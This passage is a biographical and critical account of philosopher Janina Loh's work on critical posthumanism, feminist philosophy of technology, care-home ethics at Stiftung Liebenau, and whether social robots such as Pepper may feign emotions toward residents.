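Schwerzmann makes nearly the opposite criticism. Loh promises to describe transhumanism and technological posthumanism impartially before criticising them, and Schwerzmann thinks this gives them the same standing as critical posthumanism. In Schwerzmann's view, the first two reinforce the liberal capitalism of the technology industry, and only critical posthumanism offers any criticism. Schwerzmann also argues that Loh's focus on ethics hides the politics of transhumanism, which can take effect even if transhumanists don't state it. By calling the wish for endless self-improvement natural, they confirm existing norms and the power of those who set them.

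The reviewers can both be right, since a book can separate description from criticism and still criticise unequally. The gaps Loh noted in Braidotti and Latour only partly answer Dickel's charge. Loh would also have only a partial reply to Schwerzmann, because Loh criticises transhumanists for their lack of interest in politics, while Schwerzmann argues that they already have a politics.

Schwerzmann extends the criticism to critical posthumanism itself. Critical posthumanists describe responsibility as a response in which people, nature and technology are entangled, but being involved in a response is different from taking responsibility for it. Some people's decisions have far greater effects than others', and a theory that ignores this overlooks power. The theory of responsibility in Loh's own doctoral thesis would help here, because it requires us to name who is responsible, for what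 and before whom.

### A critical posthumanist ethics

Loh's fourth book, which is also Loh's habilitation project, is meant to turn critical posthumanism into an ethics. A conversation with the psychologist Ralph Sichler in *Das Humane oder Posthumane in der Psychologie?* (Loh and Sichler 2022) describes the book's subject as an inclusive ethics of companionship for "spaces of knowledge". H-BRS's curriculum vitae for Loh, which ends before the professorship, lists the project as under way with the working title "a Critical Posthumanist Ethics".

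Loh published part of the groundwork in the chapter "Posthumanism and Ethics", in the *Palgrave Handbook of Critical Posthumanism* (2022), which contrasts exclusive with inclusive ethics. An exclusive ethics starts with separate agents and objects and only then considers how they relate. Loh blames this approach for structural discrimination and for the treatment of living beings as things. The chapter presents Haraway's ethics of kinship, Barad's ethics of entanglement, Braidotti's ethics of becoming and Patricia MacCormack's vitalistic ethics as inclusive alternatives. Loh had already applied the label "exclusive" to transhumanism in the title of a keynote at Ars Electronica's *Symposium 'Unheimliche Freunde'* in September 2020.

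The May 2021 conversation with Sichler sets out two premises. The first is that nobody can define what something is without making a moral judgement, which extends Loh's argument about technology to definitions. The second is that relations come before the beings they relate, so we can only say afterwards who the subjects were and which things were merely present.

Loh had already adopted Haraway's relational view of responsibility, and here treats autonomy as relational too. Loh's example is "autokoinony", which nobody can have alone. The feminist philosopher Sarah Hoagland formed the term from the Greek words for self and community.

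Sichler objects by citing Sophocles' Antigone, who defies King Creon's ban on burying her brother and dies for it, and asks whether she is not alone. Loh replies that such a detached moral subject is an illusion. The story partly supports Loh, since Antigone acts because of her tie to her brother and, as she sees it, to the law of the gods. But Creon punishes only her, which raises the same difficulty as Hanson's murder case. Loh grants that in everyday life we sometimes have to hold on to the idea of acting subjects. The ethics will need a rule for when to do so.

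Critics often accuse critical posthumanists of wanting to throw out all categories. Loh calls this nonsense but admits that the language of Haraway, Braidotti and Barad can sound arrogant and threatening. As in robot ethics, Loh would keep boundaries between kinds of beings, as long as we accept responsibility for where we draw them and redraw them when necessary. Sichler suspects that a self-critical humanist could say the same. Loh answers that humanists usually still put the individual first and give human beings a special rank.

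As a practical example, Loh discusses people who feel that a healthy leg does not belong to them and want a surgeon to remove it. Loh wants us to talk to them first, instead of calling them ill at once as most of us would. The aim is to understand, in Arendt's sense, without deciding in advance where the conversation should lead. Loh asks for the same restraint towards people who love a robot toy, and calls it arrogant to tell them that their love is not real.

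This would change how a judgement begins more than how it ends. Even after the best possible conversation, the surgeon has to operate or refuse, and Loh offers no criterion for that choice. When the discussion turned to helplines for suicidal callers, Loh also asked for open-ended understanding but felt badly placed to lay down rules. Schwerzmann found this moment of decision, which a helpline worker cannot avoid, missing in critical posthumanism.

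### The Vienna workshop and the 2019 volume

In the genderstudies article, Loh knows of no feminist position worth mentioning in technological posthumanism and very few in transhumanism, whereas feminists hold most critical posthumanist positions. One of the few feminist transhumanists is the lawyer Martine Rothblatt, who expects virtual worlds to free people from fixed sex and gender. Loh sees an overlap with critical posthumanism but points out that Rothblatt still wants to improve the human being as humanism understands it.

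On 25 and 26 October 2018, Loh and Coeckelbergh held a workshop on feminist philosophy of technology at the University of Vienna. In *Gegen die politische Immobilisierung durch Techno-Mythen*, Schröder reports that participants disagreed about what to do with the category "human". Rick Dolphijn and Nina Lykke wanted to break it open, and Lykke called for equality between all forms of existence. Lucy Suchman, who spoke about automated weapons, argued that machines cannot imitate human awareness of a situation. She warned that if people neglect such differences, dehumanisation could become posthumanism's "evil twin sister". She proposed a "strategic humanism" that keeps the distinction between human and machine for critical purposes.

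Automated weapons are a good test of the dispute. If one kills a civilian, investigators have to distinguish the people who deployed it from the machine, and the idea that all forms of existence are equal is of little use for this. Loh's position is closer to Suchman's on this point, since it allows boundaries as long as somebody takes responsibility for them.

The workshop led to *Feminist Philosophy of Technology* (Loh and Coeckelbergh 2019), an English-language volume published by J.B. Metzler. It contains an introduction by Loh and fourteen other chapters, on subjects from sex robots to Argentina's gender identity law. Loh's chapter surveys feminist work on particular artefacts, then feminist criticism of technology and science as a whole, and ends with a plea for a "feminist technoscientific utopia".

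Rose (2020), in *Review of Janina Loh and Mark Coeckelbergh (Eds.) (2019)*, summarises Loh's argument for a "holistic approach" to feminist technology, which considers artefacts together with the social, legal and economic structures around them. An earlier collection, *Feminist Technology* (2010), had concentrated on material things such as breast pumps and drugs that suppress menstruation. On this view, a technology is feminist if it contributes to the equality of all people, whether or not women developed it. Loh also criticises science in patriarchal societies for a kind of "murder" of those dismissed as unobjective. Loh's proposed remedy comes from critical posthumanism and would also bring relations between humans and non-humans into the moral sphere.

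Loh's criterion is hard to apply because it judges technologies by their effects. In the same volume, Jordi Vallverdú and Sarah Boix discuss ectogenesis, the growth of a foetus outside the womb. It could free women from the burdens of pregnancy, but Vallverdú and Boix fear that men would value women less if they no longer needed them for reproduction. By Loh's criterion, the same device could be feminist in one society and not in another. This fits the holistic approach, but it means that an engineer can't tell from the design alone whether a device is feminist. Another chapter, by Michael Ahmadi and colleagues, offers some help by discussing "living labs", in which future users take part in development.

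Rose admires the volume's diversity but notes that it has no discussion of disabled women and technology, and too little on women's lives in cultures of the Global South.

### The textbook of 2025

Loh's *Feministische Technikphilosophie*, a 324-page textbook, appeared with the Bielefeld publisher transcript in 2025. Thomas (2026), in *Toni Loh*, reviewed it for a German journal on the teaching of philosophy and ethics. The announcement of a reading in Stuttgart that November, PhilEvents' *Adele shows her breasts to the men*, outlines its central ideas. Loh begins with the question of how people in the Global North produce knowledge and whom they exclude, a question close to Rose's second criticism. Loh then goes through the main currents of the field:

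- Cyborg feminism goes back to Haraway's essay of 1985, which used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to attack the opposition between nature and technology.
- Cyberfeminists of the 1990s saw the internet as a place for feminist art and politics.
- Technofeminism, a term associated with the sociologist Judy Wajcman, holds that gender and technology shape each other.
- Xenofeminists reject appeals to nature and want to use technology to abolish gender as a system of power.
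- Glitch feminism comes from the curator Legacy Russell, who treats the glitch, a technical error, as a model for refusing the categories of male and female.

Loh connects these currents with identity, reproduction, intimacy and care work, and uses exercises to start discussion. In one exercise, participants analyse an image from an introductory linguistics course. The sentence about Adele in the event's title reads like a grammar example, with a subject, a direct object and an indirect object. "Adele shows her passport to the officials" would teach the same grammar, so the lesson did not require the title's version, from which students also learn something about women.

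## Stiftung Liebenau, social robots and the professorship at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg

In September 2021, Loh took over the ethics office of Stiftung Liebenau. The foundation's ethics committee had already published guidance on assisted suicide and on residents who stop eating in order to die.

Stiftung Liebenau, a social enterprise with a Catholic background, celebrated its 150th anniversary in 2020. It runs care homes, clinics, vocational training and services for people with disabilities. According to an issue of its magazine, *anstifter 1* (2022), it works in six European countries. The same issue commemorates the 512 people whom the Nazi state deported from Liebenau and Rosenharz in 1940 and 1941, during its campaign to murder disabled people.

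### The ethics office and its committee

Loh's post was a *Stabsstelle*, a unit that advises an organisation's leadership from outside the ordinary chain of command. H-BRS says the post included the "management" of the ethics committee and of an ethics circle shared with other organisations, but this does not establish that Loh chaired the committee.

The committee writes opinions for the whole foundation. According to Stiftung Liebenau's *Beihilfe zum Suizid* (2016), the committee adopted its opinion on assisted suicide in September 2014, and the foundation's board approved it. Stiftung Liebenau's *Stellungnahme zum Freiwilligen Verzicht auf Nahrung und Flüssigkeit (FVNF)* (2020) addresses people who freely decide to stop eating and drinking. The committee regards this as a form of suicide if the person is very old or seriously ill but not yet dying, but not if the person is already dying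 and wants to shorten the suffering. It considers this difference important from a Christian standpoint but not from a secular one, since Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to a self-determined death in 2020.

The practical advice is the same for both. Staff must not force anyone to eat, but they should keep offering meals and treat symptoms such as a dry mouth. They may refuse to take part on grounds of conscience. A carer can therefore act without first deciding whether the resident is committing suicide. Loh's posthumanist ethics had lacked such guidance for making decisions in practice.

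Another opinion from before Loh's time fits less well with Loh's philosophy. In Stiftung Liebenau's *Unterstützung der Elternschaft von Menschen mit Behinderungen*, dated July 2019, the committee lists abilities that responsible parents need, such as understanding what a birth will demand of them. It says staff should gently talk people with disabilities out of wanting a child if they lack these abilities, although the foundation promises full support to those who are already parents. The committee concedes that many people without disabilities also lack them. Loh's complaint about sorting beings by their properties applies here, because only people with disabilities have to show that they have the required abilities. But a child's welfare depends on what its parents can do, and a purely relational ethics would still have to take that into account.

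In Loh's first months at the foundation, the committee supported a general duty to be vaccinated against Covid-19. The German government had decided on a duty only for staff in care and health institutions, from 16 March 2022, and the foundation expected to lose 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. In South Tyrol, where the foundation also runs care homes, about 16 per cent of residential care places had at times stood empty for lack of staff after a similar rule was introduced. The committee called a general duty an expression of "solidary freedom", which would support exhausted nurses and let everyone return to ordinary life. Carers would also have had less reason to leave, since changing jobs would not have exempted them.

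Loh also joined the foundation's working group on equality. An essay on diversity in the same issue of the magazine is signed "jl" and is presumably Loh's. It argues that society often treats people it calls disabled as objects to be managed. At the foundation, according to the essay, they learn to act for themselves and take responsibility, starting with their own bodies and everyday tasks such as eating without help. Loh's thesis had described the capacity for responsibility as something people develop gradually, and the essay makes helping them develop it part of a care worker's job.

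### An ethics for shortages

Caritas' *Ethik in Einrichtungen der Sozialen Arbeit* presents a book by the ethics circle, the Kooperationskreis Ethik, on its partners' practical work, including discussions of difficult cases and workshops on values. Bernhard Preusche, who had earlier run both the circle and the ethics office, wrote the invitation to a conference in July 2019, Kooperationskreis Ethik's *Verantwortung und Transparenz* (2019). He called responsibility a relational concept and asked who is responsible, for what, and towards whom, which are three of the five elements in Loh's theory. He also warned that people like to hand their responsibility over to the law, their superiors, "processes" or the ethics committee itself.

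Loh's main event for the circle was a two-day meeting in Stuttgart on 19 and 20 June 2024, the last in a series on how society depends on social work. The programme, Kooperationskreis Ethik's *Systemrelevanz des Sozialen* (2023), sets out four challenges for care and social work, each with its own speaker:

- Limits of strain: the philosopher Elisabeth Conradi
- Diversity: Karin Joggerst, who works with the anti-bias approach
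- Technology: Loh
- Economics: Feline Tecklenburg, who works on political economy and care

Loh was also to open both days. The second day was a workshop on strain alone, because the organisers saw it as connecting the other three. They described care workers who were burnt out from physical and mental overload and angry about low pay and lack of recognition. Participants were to formulate the ethical problems in the morning and sketch solutions for their own institutions in the afternoon.

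The organisers summed up the subject as an "ethics of the economy of scarcity". The German word, *Mangelwirtschaft*, often refers to the chronic shortages of East Germany's planned economy. Here it refers to the problem of maintaining the quality of care as resources shrink. For example, a carer may be alone on a ward at night when two residents ring, one needing the toilet and the other frightened. Both have a claim to prompt help, but the carer cannot help both at once. An ethics of scarcity must provide a way to decide whom the carer should help first and who is accountable for the resident who waits.

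The organisers asked what responsibility the individual and the institution each have for dignified treatment. Loh's responsibility networks give a method for answering this. The carer is responsible for the order of the visits and the home's management for the rota. Whoever sets the budget also belongs in the network, but the programme's questions for the workshop do not mention them. Stiftung Liebenau does address them in its *Jahresbericht 2024*, where it demands that the federal government pay a larger share of benefits such as social assistance.

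Leaving them out of the workshop is risky. The organisers wanted participants to feel that they could achieve something themselves. That feeling is useful for a carer who can change how a shift runs, but it can also lead staff to blame themselves for a shortage that only a ministry or an insurer can end.

### When a robot pretends to care

Shortages also make robots attractive to care homes. In 2021, before Loh arrived, the foundation was trying out the humanoid robot Pepper, which a local university had programmed from scratch, in a home in Ehningen. Stiftung Liebenau's *anstifter 2* (2021) describes an exercise class in which Pepper told the residents it hoped they had all slept well, winked at them, announced the exercises and praised the participants. The residents had trouble understanding Pepper at first, so Ruth Track, who leads the home's support staff, repeated what it said, and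 at that stage the robot did not replace anyone's work.

A robot such as Pepper feigns emotion if it says it hopes someone slept well. Loh had discussed this kind of pretence in November 2020 on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology podcast about machine consciousness, hosted by the technology researcher Karsten Wendland. Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published the transcript as *Dass Roboter uns Emotionen vorgaukeln, kann sehr wichtig sein* ("That robots feign emotions for us can be very important").

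Loh considers simulated feeling in robots acceptable where an emotional bond helps the robot do its job, but not where the bond prevents people from doing theirs. A care robot may have to hand out medicine, wash people or lift them onto the toilet. It cannot do this properly if they find it creepy or disgusting, and acting as if it liked them can help them accept it. Loh contrasts this with Kate Darling's example of a robot that searches for mines. If soldiers become fond of the robot and it blows up, they may be too shocked or sad to do their own work.

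People can still bond with a robot that does not simulate feelings. Loh mentions a woman in Germany who has a relationship with a model aeroplane, and considers people's capacity to become attached to almost anything an ability, not a defect. Soldiers may likewise grow fond of a mine-searching robot that shows no feelings.

Jascha Bareis, a researcher at the same institute, objected that robots deceive us because they smile and say they are sad when they are only calculating. Bareis compared this to the betrayal someone feels on discovering that a lover was pretending, and asked whether care homes should have to tell residents the truth about their robots.

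Loh replied that actors also show feelings they probably do not have, and that audiences value them for it. Loh therefore rejected the assumption that feigning is always bad. The example is a good reply to that general claim, but theatre audiences know they are watching a play, and Loh did not say whether residents have to know what the robot is.

The ethics committee noted in its 2020 opinion that most people in care homes have dementia or other impairments. A resident who learns that Pepper is a machine may forget it by the next day. Staff would have to repeat the explanation and would need a policy for residents who can no longer understand it. Relatives could agree to the robot on a resident's behalf, but the resident would still be mistaken about what it is.

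Bareis's comparison with the false lover also has a weakness, because the lover chose to lie, while Pepper has no intentions. If anyone deceives the residents, it is the people who wrote Pepper's lines or decided to use it, and under Loh's theory of responsibility the complaint would go to them. How serious the deception is depends on what the residents come to rely on. A human instructor may also say "I hope you slept well" out of politeness, but it is more serious if a lonely resident confides in a robot every evening and turns down visitors because the robot seems to care more.

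In this last case, the robot would pass Loh's test if its job were to keep the resident company, because it would be doing that job very well. The test needs a further question about who chose the job and why. Loh raises it in the same conversation, asking who has the authority to decide on a robot's tasks, how the robot affects the people who work alongside it, and what happens to the data it collects. When Pepper was introduced, Alexander Lahl, who then managed the foundation's care homes, promised that human contact would always come first, a promise that will be hardest to keep on the understaffed night shift.

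Asked where robot makers should stop, Loh named technology that discriminates against people or stirs up hatred against them as the absolute limit, and did not mention deception. Loh said existing systems already did this and recommended that manufacturers employ as diverse a staff as possible, as a first step but not a complete remedy. Loh also hoped that society would come to see diversity, including relationships with robots, as a value in itself. The board of Stiftung Liebenau disagreed about diversity in general, writing in its 2022 magazine that it is not a value in itself and can divide a society that has no common foundation.

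Loh later returned to these attachments in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, co-edited with Wulf Loh. Ingram Academic describes him as an assistant professor at the University of Tübingen who supervises technology development projects. The title raises the question of whether people live well with social robots. Honesty alone cannot settle this, because a resident who knows exactly what the robot is may still live worse with it if it replaces the people who used to visit.

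### Could the machine feel something after all?

Bareis took it for granted that robots cannot feel. When Wendland asked whether machines could ever experience themselves as alive, Loh said they did not know. Loh holds what they call the weak AI thesis, that it is enough for a machine to simulate abilities such as empathy or intelligence. The strong thesis is that machines will one day really have these abilities. Loh regards this as a claim about a machine's inner nature, while the weak thesis concerns only what we can observe.

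Loh's reason is that we often cannot check what another being is like inside, an objection they had already raised to property-based moral status. Loh cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat, and adds that we credit other humans with consciousness because they look and behave roughly as we do.

This caution is hard to reconcile with the theatre argument. Saying that a care robot only acts as if it likes someone implies that it doesn't. If Loh really leaves open whether machines have an inner life, the strict answer to Bareis would be that nobody knows whether the robot is pretending.

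Loh also extends the relational view of responsibility to consciousness, which would then belong to a whole arrangement of interacting beings and not to its parts. This claim about what consciousness is goes beyond observation, and care work provides a counterexample. A resident can be in pain while alone in a room. Defenders of the relational view can reply that relations with others have shaped even this resident, but the pain still belongs to one person, whom the nurse has to identify before giving a painkiller.

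### The return to a university

Loh returned to academic life in stages, first as an honorary professor at H-BRS while still working at Liebenau. The post was at the university's Centre for Ethics and Responsibility and covered the ethics of technology and its social contexts. The organisers of the Stuttgart conference were already using the title "Prof." for Loh in November 2023, and Loh gave the inaugural lecture on 25 April 2024. The lecture's title, as given in Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Antrittsvorlesung von Honorarprofessor:in Dr. Janina Loh* (2024), combines two German idioms for being crazy, "a wheel off" and "a screw loose", with a critical ethics of technology in the social sector.

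Loh became full professor of applied ethics, with a focus on ethics and transformation, in October 2024. The professorship belongs to the same centre and to the university's Department of Social Policy and Social Security Studies.

It is unclear whether Loh has left Stiftung Liebenau, or when. H-BRS still describes the post in the present tense and gives no end date, but the same text does not mention the full professorship and may be out of date. phil.cologne describes Loh as a certified anti-bias facilitator but does not mention the foundation. The last dated evidence of Loh holding the post is from June 2024, when H-BRS announced a guest lecture by Loh as the foundation's ethics officer, two weeks before the Stuttgart conference.

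Loh now also researches the ethics of polyamory. Michael Kühler's page at FH Dortmund lists a 2025 handbook chapter on the subject by Kühler, Henning, Lambing and Loh. In the winter semester of 2026/27, Loh is teaching six courses, on general ethics, ethics in digitalisation and sustainability, robot ethics and AI, bioethics, discrimination, and tools for reflective judgement.
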